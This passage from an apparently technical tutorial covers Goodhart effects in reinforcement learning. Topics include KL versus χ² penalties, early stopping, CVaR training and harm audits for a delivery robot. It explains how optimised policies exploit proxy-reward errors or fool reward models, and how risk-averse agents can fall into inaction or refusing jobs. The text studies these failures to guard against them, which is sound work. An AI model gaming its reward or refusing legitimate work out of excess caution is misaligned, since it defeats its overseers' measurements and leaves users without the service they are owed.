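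Liu and colleagues also tried a narrower set of candidates, in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features. With only the proxy's features, the worst-case return of this linear version was 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the epidemic one. When they added the features that the true reward uses and the proxy omits, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the epidemic simulation, most of the weight in the worst-case reward was then on the added feature, the political cost of restrictions. A certificate covers only the rewards in its candidate set, so one based on listed features can miss harm that depends on an unlisted feature. The linear version still had a higher true reward than the general one in both simulations. A team can also read its weights to see which of the listed features the policy is most exposed to.

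### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Most language model developers use a KL penalty, and how well it protects them depends on how large the reward's errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normal distributions have light tails, and financial returns are a common example of heavy tails.

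Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference. Such a policy copies the reference nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output for which the proxy's error is enormous. Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. The new policy raises the probability of exceeding some high threshold t to $t^{-0.8}$ and leaves the relative probabilities of outputs on each side of t unchanged. Kwa and colleagues plot a similar case, and the figures below apply their construction to this simpler distribution.

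| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.057 | 16,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0016% | 23.8 | 0.0005 | 250 million |
| 1 billion | 0.000006% | 94.6 | 0.000003 | 4 trillion |

As the threshold rises, the proxy gain grows without limit while the KL from the reference policy shrinks towards zero. If the true value has light tails, a policy with almost no KL can't change the average true value by much, so the true gain also shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Using KL between occupancy measures instead of actions doesn't solve the problem, because the same result holds.

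The last column shows why χ² behaves differently. If the error X has standard deviation σ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[X]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(L-1)(X-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[X])\big]\le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The same inequality holds for the true value, so the proxy gain is also limited whenever the error and the true value both have finite variance. In the example, the error's variance is 0.75, so any policy that gains 94.6 from errors must have a χ² of at least 94.6²/0.75, or about 12,000. Bounding KL does not limit the gain in this way, because KL grows slowly with L. An output that the new policy produces 1,000 times as often as the reference adds 6.9 to the KL each time it occurs, but 999 to χ².

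But if the variance is infinite, as when the chance of exceeding x is $1/x^{1.5}$, the same construction also defeats a χ² penalty. The inequality only limits how much the policy can gain from errors. To show that the true value goes up, the team also needs a correlation and the bounds that depend on it.

When errors are light-tailed, a bounded KL limits the proxy gain. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if such errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has light tails and no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

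The error's independence from the true value matters here. In one of the paper's examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error averages zero whatever the true value is, but it is nonzero only for mediocre outputs, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for higher scores can't push the average true value much above 1.

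To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference policy. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's responses. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

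Samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was about 1.9 points above Llama's average, but Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for such a large divergence. This is reassuring about the two reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that its errors are light-tailed.

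Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find the catastrophic policies, since that depends on how the optimisation proceeds. They also point out that earlier experiments by Gao and others found true quality falling under heavy optimisation, even though reward models seem to have light tails. They suspect that the reward models' errors aren't independent of true quality, which would mean that a KL penalty alone can't explain RLHF's success. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce another error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

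### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A team can stop optimising early instead of adding a penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when to stop. It treats a reward function as a list of numbers, one for each state and action, and therefore as a direction in space. It ignores differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies, then measures the gap between the proxy and the true reward as an angle θ. The team has to supply an upper limit for θ.

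A policy's occupancy measure is a point in the same space as the rewards, and the policy's expected return under a reward depends on how far the point lies in that reward's direction. Optimisation first moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. The set of achievable occupancy measures has flat sides, and when the point reaches one, it can only move along that side. This movement still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return, so the true return can rise for a while and then fall.

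Suppose the proxy and the true reward are at most 30 degrees apart. If the next update moves at 50 degrees to the proxy, it is at most 80 degrees from the true reward, so the true return still rises. An update at 65 degrees could be 95 degrees from the true reward, and the true return could fall. The team can detect this without knowing the true reward. It divides the proxy gain from each update by the distance that the occupancy measure moved, and stops before the first update for which

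$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times\text{length of the proxy vector}.$$

With a proxy of length 1 and an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5. The first update scores cos 50° = 0.64 and passes, while the second scores cos 65° = 0.42 and doesn't.

If this gain per distance keeps falling during training, as it does for an idealised optimiser, stopping here gives the best worst-case return of any policy along the training path. The rule has the same form as the condition for a certified gain near a reference policy. A correlation r corresponds to an angle θ with cosine r and sine $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a max-min objective over all policies. Its penalty contains tan θ, which equals the $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ in Liu and colleagues' penalty. The main difference is that the angle, unlike the correlation, doesn't weight steps by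 how often a reference policy takes them.

The experiments tested the rule on small grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated environments, with random pairs of proxy and true rewards. Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, and with early stopping this never happened. But the rule also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as the return could fall under at least one reward within the angle, and the true reward usually isn't that one.

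If the team's limit on θ is too large, the team stops sooner than necessary and loses some return. If the limit is too small, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. The calculation also needs the occupancy measure after each update, and in a large environment, estimates of it are noisy and take a lot of computation.

### Estimating the correlation when harm is rare

All these guarantees depend on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which the team has to estimate. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling a sample of the reference policy's steps with the true reward, perhaps through careful human judgement, and computing the correlation with a confidence interval. If the correlation across 200 labelled steps is 0.6, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.68. A cautious team would use 0.50, which lowers the largest χ² at which it can still certify a proxy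 gain of 1 from 1.56 to about 1.34. Steps from the same run resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is greater than this interval implies.

Overestimating r is the dangerous mistake. A policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2 appears to guarantee a gain of 0.46 if the team believes r is 0.9. But if r is really 0.6, the true reward could fall by 0.2.

Correlation is also an average over the steps that the reference policy takes, so it gives almost no information about rare ones. Suppose the robot's controller bumps into a pedestrian on one step in 10,000. The proxy gives that step an ordinary score, which is 40 standard deviations too high, and is exactly right on every other step. The correlation is still 0.93. A sample of 1,000 labelled steps has a 90 per cent chance of containing no collisions, in which case the estimated correlation is 1.

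At r = 1 the penalty is zero, because the formulas treat the proxy as the true reward. A new policy could gain 1 standard deviation of proxy reward by pushing through crowds and colliding on 5 per cent of its steps, while its true reward would fall by about 1 standard deviation of the proxy. Its χ² would be about 25, far above the limit of 7.25 for the real correlation. The correct penalty would have flagged this policy, but the team loses that protection because it never labelled a collision.

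The following checks cover the main weaknesses:

1. Measure the reference policy's harm directly. The guarantee compares the new policy with the reference, so a reference that drives through the courtyard makes a poor standard of safety.
2. Label extra examples of rare and dangerous steps, and weight them by how often they really occur when computing r. Use the low end of the interval.
3. Estimate m and χ² from fresh runs of the finished policy, with a newly trained discriminator. The real χ² can't be smaller than m², so a smaller estimate means that the discriminator has missed something.
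4. Look separately for steps that the reference policy never took. If there are any, treat the policy as uncertified whatever the formula gives.
5. Compute the bound. If it is negative, the new policy may still be an improvement, as the max-min policies were in all five environments, but the team has to measure harm to find out.

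## Choosing the degree of risk aversion and watching for failure

Measuring harm takes more runs than most teams expect, and measuring a tail average takes more than a mean does. These requirements limit how finely a team can tune its agent's risk aversion.

### How many runs the tail needs

CVaR at α = 0.01 from 1,000 runs is the average of only the 10 worst runs. If returns follow a normal distribution, its standard error is about 0.145 standard deviations, compared with 0.032 for the mean of all 1,000 runs. The team would need about 21 times as many runs to estimate the CVaR as precisely as the mean.

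Real tails are often less smooth than this. Suppose the delivery robot returns 12 on almost every trip, but −100 on the one trip in 500 when it falls into a canal. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is −10.4. A sample of 1,000 trips contains two falls on average. But it has a 14 per cent chance of containing none, which gives an estimate of 12, and a 14 per cent chance of containing four or more, which gives an estimate of about −33 or lower.

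Rare harm is even harder to measure. A sample of runs can miss it, as can the labelled steps used to estimate a correlation. If an injury happens on 1 run in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the injury, and the team would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. After n runs without an incident, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n, so after 1,000 such runs the rate could still be almost three incidents per thousand.

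Comparing two settings also takes a lot of data. Suppose a team audits 1,000 runs at each of two values of λ and finds 12 incidents at one and 4 at the other. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. With 10,000 runs at each value and 120 incidents against 40, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

### Setting α, λ and the pessimism penalty

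The level α should be larger than the frequency of the bad outcome that the team wants to make rarer. Suppose a policy returns −20 in 5 per cent of runs and 10 in the rest, and a better policy cuts the bad runs to 2 per cent. At α = 0.01 both policies have a CVaR of −20, because the worst 1 per cent of runs all return −20 under either, so the objective does not favour the better policy. At α = 0.1 the better policy raises the CVaR from −5 to 4.

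A small α also needs more data. To have 100 runs in the tail, a team needs 1,000 runs at α = 0.1 and 10,000 at α = 0.01.

After fixing α, the team should choose λ based on audited harm rather than the proxy's CVaR. The proxy's CVaR never falls as λ rises, so choosing λ to maximize it would always lead to λ = 1.

The team can set β in PEVI's penalty for thin data, $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, by deciding how many records an attractive estimate needs before the robot acts on it. Suppose a few fast trips through the service tunnel suggest a return of 16, which is 4.2 more than the bridge. If the team wants 100 recorded trips before the robot can choose the tunnel, β should be about 4.2 × √100 = 42, ignoring the small penalty on the well-recorded bridge. The drawback is that a route that really is 1 point better than the bridge then needs 42², or about 1,760, recorded trips before the robot will use it,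 and a robot that never explores won't record those trips.

The same reasoning applies to a penalty on disagreement between reward models. The team can raise the penalty as long as it corrects more choices on the test pairs than it spoils.

### Why CVaR training can ignore success

A well-chosen α doesn't help if training fails to find the policy with the best CVaR. The standard algorithm runs the current policy N times, keeps the worst αN runs, and adjusts the policy according to how far each of them fell below the cutoff. At α = 0.05 it discards 95 per cent of the data, including every run in which the agent found a good strategy, a problem Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

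In the Guarded Maze, the agent loses 1 point per step for up to 32 steps. It soon learned to avoid the guarded short path, and it reached the target by the safe long path in up to half of its training runs. But the algorithm learned only from the worst 5 per cent of runs, which never included these successes. After about 10 updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in the worst runs of most batches. These runs all returned exactly −32, so none fell below the cutoff and the policy had almost nothing left to learn from.

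A larger batch makes this worse. If a fraction b of the policy's runs share the same lowest return, and b is larger than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}.$$

With 400 runs per batch, α = 0.05 and b = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

Greenberg and colleagues combined two remedies. The first gradually lowers α from 1 to its target level over the first 80 per cent of training, a schedule that Chaudhary and colleagues later used for language models. The second trains a sampler to find the conditions that lead to low returns, such as a guard who charges a higher fee, and has the simulator produce them more often. The algorithm then weights each run by the original probability of its conditions divided by their new probability, so that the estimates still describe the original environment.

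In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined the gradual schedule with the difficult conditions. With the schedule alone, it learned the risky short path and had stopped trying the long one by the time α was small. With the difficult conditions alone, it still did not learn from its successes. In a driving task at α = 0.01, where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely, the combination reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training had a worse CVaR in this task than training on the plain average.

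Teams can also use the sampler to check which conditions score badly under the proxy. For the delivery robot, it would raise the drawbridge more often but probably wouldn't add many pedestrians, because a collision loses only 2 points. If the team expected more pedestrians and instead sees more raised drawbridges, it knows that its risk aversion is aimed at the wrong outcomes.

The team can use the same weighting to measure harm with fewer runs, as long as it chooses the conditions. If most collisions happen on market days, which are one day in 50, it can make half of the simulated days market days. Each market-day run counts as 1/25 of a run when the team computes the collision rate.

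### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Two newer methods learn from every run and don't require control over the conditions. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the runs but reduces any return above a cap to the cap. It proves that if the cap equals the α-quantile of the returns from the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return gives a policy with the best CVaR.

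For example, the delivery robot's courtyard route has the best CVaR at α = 0.2, and its quantile at that level is 10. With returns capped at 10, the courtyard averages 10 and the bridge averages 8.6, so the robot chooses the courtyard, as it would with CVaR.

Since the right cap is unknown in practice, the algorithm moves it gradually towards the current policy's α-quantile, but never below a minimum. Mead and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the Guarded Maze with six training seeds. Return capping found the safe path in all six. A version of CVaR training built on PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found it in two, took the risky path in one and never learned to reach the target in three. The original CVaR algorithm never learned to reach the target.

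The method is sensitive to the minimum cap. In both mazes tested, the agent took the risky path when the minimum was set to the theoretically correct value, but a lower minimum worked. In a simulated moon landing, the lowest minimum did not reliably produce the best policy, and the researchers had to derive a higher minimum from a trained risk-neutral policy.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) combines the standard CVaR update with one based on quantiles. An algorithm can learn a quantile step by step, as ordinary methods learn an average, so every run contributes to the quantile update. Combining the two doesn't change the objective, because CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α.

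Luo and Delage collected only 20 runs per update, so at α = 0.1 the standard algorithm had two runs to learn from. Over ten seeds, their method settled on the safe path in a maze, while return capping got high returns but did not always choose it. This comparison may be unfair to return capping, because they appear to have used the theoretically correct cap, which had worked badly as a minimum in the earlier mazes. In their moon-landing task, only their method landed on the safe side almost every time. They have not proved that the quantile updates lead to the best policy whatever the starting point.

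In all of these tasks, as in the toxicity experiments, the reward already accounts for the danger. A better training method would only make the delivery robot cross the courtyard more reliably.

### Wrong labels and small α

A tail objective can also magnify mistakes in the human judgements behind a learned reward. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that maximises CVaR while learning its reward from comparisons between each of its runs and a fixed reference run. Over K runs, an adversary may reverse up to C of the answers. They prove an upper limit on the total CVaR that the agent loses while learning. If the agent knows how the environment behaves, the main terms are proportional to

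$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{C}{\alpha}.$$

Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles the first term, which comes from learning from correct answers, and quadruples the second, which comes from the reversed answers. The second term grows faster because CVaR can multiply the weight of a single run by up to 1/α, and the reversed answers may be about exactly the runs in the tail.

This is only an upper limit on the damage. Ni and Lai ran their experiments on a small artificial problem and kept α at 0.2, so they did not test how the damage changes with α. Their remedy gives less weight to the comparisons the learner is most uncertain about. With up to 20 of 6,000 answers reversed, its loss was roughly half that of a version that guarded against reversed answers but weighted every comparison equally.

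A version that assumed all the answers were correct sometimes lost even less. But with 80 reversed answers and known transitions, its confidence range excluded the true reward at some point in every trial. A team that uses a small α should therefore have a second person check the labels on the lowest-scoring runs and on runs unlike the rest.

### When the agent does too little

Too much caution can reduce return without making anything safer. Greenberg and colleagues simulated a server-rental service with a sudden peak in demand about every 72 hours. The agent trained with the standard CVaR algorithm always kept eight servers running, while the one trained with the two remedies usually kept five and added more during peaks. The second agent's average cost was 33 per cent lower than the first's and its CVaR cost was 17 per cent lower, so the first agent's extra servers resulted from poor training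 and gave no added protection. A comparison with a risk-neutral agent is a better guide to the effect of caution. The second agent's average cost was 7 per cent higher than the risk-neutral agent's, and its CVaR cost was 44 per cent lower.

Agents can also stop acting altogether. In a betting game that Mead and colleagues used, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 per cent chance of winning. Betting everything each time gains about 252 tokens on average but loses all 16 in 74 per cent of games. The standard CVaR algorithm learned to bet nothing, even though a sensible cautious policy makes smaller bets and comes out ahead even in its bad games.

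Inaction is sometimes the best policy under the objective. Suppose a robot can refuse a job, which ends the run with a return of 0. A difficult job returns 15 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise, for a mean of 12.5. A robot that maximises CVaR will refuse these jobs at any α below one-sixth. With α fixed at 0.1, a robot will refuse them once λ exceeds about 0.56.

Whether refusing prevents harm depends on what the robot does instead. A robot that gives up halfway through a task and stops on a pedestrian crossing may be more dangerous than one that continues. The reward for doing nothing also needs to be realistic. In the original Guarded Maze, the step penalty stopped after 32 steps, so wandering forever had a better CVaR than taking the short path. Mead and colleagues removed the 32-step limit for their tests.

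To catch these problems, a team can log completed jobs, refusals and run lengths alongside the returns. It should also compute the CVaR of doing nothing. If a trained policy's CVaR is no better than that when better policies are known to exist, the training has failed.

### Warning signs

The table lists signs that risk aversion or pessimism may be making things worse.

| Sign | Possible cause | Next check |
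|---|---|---|
| Audited harm rises as shortfall falls | The steadier policies are the harmful ones | Go back to the last safe λ and find out which behaviour changed |
| The variance of the return collapses while the mean stays high | The agent has found a safe routine or a reliable exploit | Watch a random sample of runs, including the highest-scoring ones |
| Reward models disagree less as training continues | The policy produces outputs that fool all of them | Have an outside judge score early and late outputs |
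| The policy visits states that are rare in the data | The penalty is too weak, or conditions have changed | Restore the previous policy and audit the unfamiliar runs |
| The worst runs all have the same return | CVaR training has stalled | Start with a larger α, or cap the returns |
| Runs get shorter or refusals increase | The agent prefers inaction | Count harm per completed job |

Some of these signs can also appear when nothing is wrong. The Careful and Exploit policies both had zero variance, but only one did harm. Disagreement between reward models may also shrink because the policy has returned to familiar, acceptable answers, so an outside judge has to score the answers.

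Before launch, the team should decide how many incidents in a week will trigger an alarm. Suppose the robot makes 500 trips a week and the audited rate is 4 incidents per 1,000 trips, so the team expects two incidents a week. An alarm set at six or more would go off by chance in about 1.7 per cent of weeks. If the true rate tripled, the alarm would go off in 55 per cent of weeks, and the team would have an 80 per cent chance of catching the change within two weeks. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms.

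### One decision with two possible audits

All the figures in this example are invented. The team fixes α at 0.1, trains the robot at four values of λ and audits 10,000 runs at each, using video kept out of training. An incident is a collision with a pedestrian. The table gives two possible audit results, A and B, with the same proxy returns.

| λ | Mean proxy return | Shortfall | Incidents per 1,000 runs, A | Incidents per 1,000 runs, B |
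|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 2.0 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 11.94 | 1.4 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 11.82 | 1.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 11.52 | 0.7 | 4 | 11 |

In version A, risk aversion helps, and the team has to decide how much to use. Moving from λ = 0 to 0.25 loses 0.06 points per run and prevents 3 incidents per 1,000 runs, so the team gives up 20 points for each incident prevented. It gives up 30 points per incident when moving from 0.25 to 0.5, and 300 when moving from 0.5 to 1. The proxy's penalty for a collision is 38 points too small, so the team should give up at most 38 points to prevent one, which makes λ = 0.5 the right choice. The evidence that moving from 0.5 to 1 prevents incidents is also weak, because the difference between 50 incidents and 40 could easily be due to chance.

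Before deploying that policy, the team should check that the robot still does its job. If it refused 40 per cent of jobs at λ = 0.5, the 5 incidents per 1,000 runs would be 8.3 per 1,000 trips made. Most of the improvement over λ = 0.25 would then come from the robot staying at the depot. The team should also repeat the audit in unusually crowded conditions and compare the severity of the incidents as well as their number.

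In version B, the team should set λ to 0. Setting it to 0.25 slightly reduces return and prevents no incidents that the audit could detect. Setting it to 1 raises the number of incidents from 40 to 110, an increase far too large to be chance.

Next, the team can sort the incidents by route. If the extra incidents happened in the courtyard, the robot is probably avoiding delays at the bridge by driving among pedestrians. The team can then raise the collision penalty to 40 points and train again at all four values of λ. A courtyard trip with a collision would return −28 instead of 10, which would put it in the tail, and the new audit might look like version A. If incidents still rise with λ, the reward probably leaves out some other harm, and λ should stay at 0 until the team finds it.

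### Repairing the reward, adding a limit or asking people

Version B still has 4 incidents per 1,000 runs with risk aversion turned off. If the team can detect collisions during training and roughly agree on how heavily to penalize them, it should correct the reward. This is worth trying in version A too. The team can then repeat the audit to find out whether risk aversion still helps.

A limit works better if the team can measure the harm but can't agree on how much weight to give it against the reward. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) give each kind of harm its own signal and limit that signal's CVaR. Their algorithm adds the signals to the main reward with adjustable weights, and raises each weight while the policy breaks the corresponding limit. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train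 on the combined reward. Their guarantee assumes, among other things, that some policy can meet every limit by some margin.

They apply CVaR to the worst steps rather than the worst runs. This is useful for a graded signal, such as the robot's speed when it is within a metre of someone. If the signal is just −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and collisions occur on a fraction p of steps that is smaller than α, the CVaR is −p/α, so limiting the collision rate directly has the same effect.

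If neither the reward nor a sensor reliably registers the danger, the robot should ask a person. Suppose that in version B the robot meets a crowd it can't classify on 1 per cent of trips, and an operator takes three minutes to answer. Asking lowers the average score by 0.03 points per run. If the operator prevents 1 incident per 1,000 runs, the robot loses 30 points for each incident prevented, which is less than the 38 points the team would give up. If operators took five minutes, the loss would be 50 points, and the team would need to answer faster or have the robot ask only about the most doubtful crowds.
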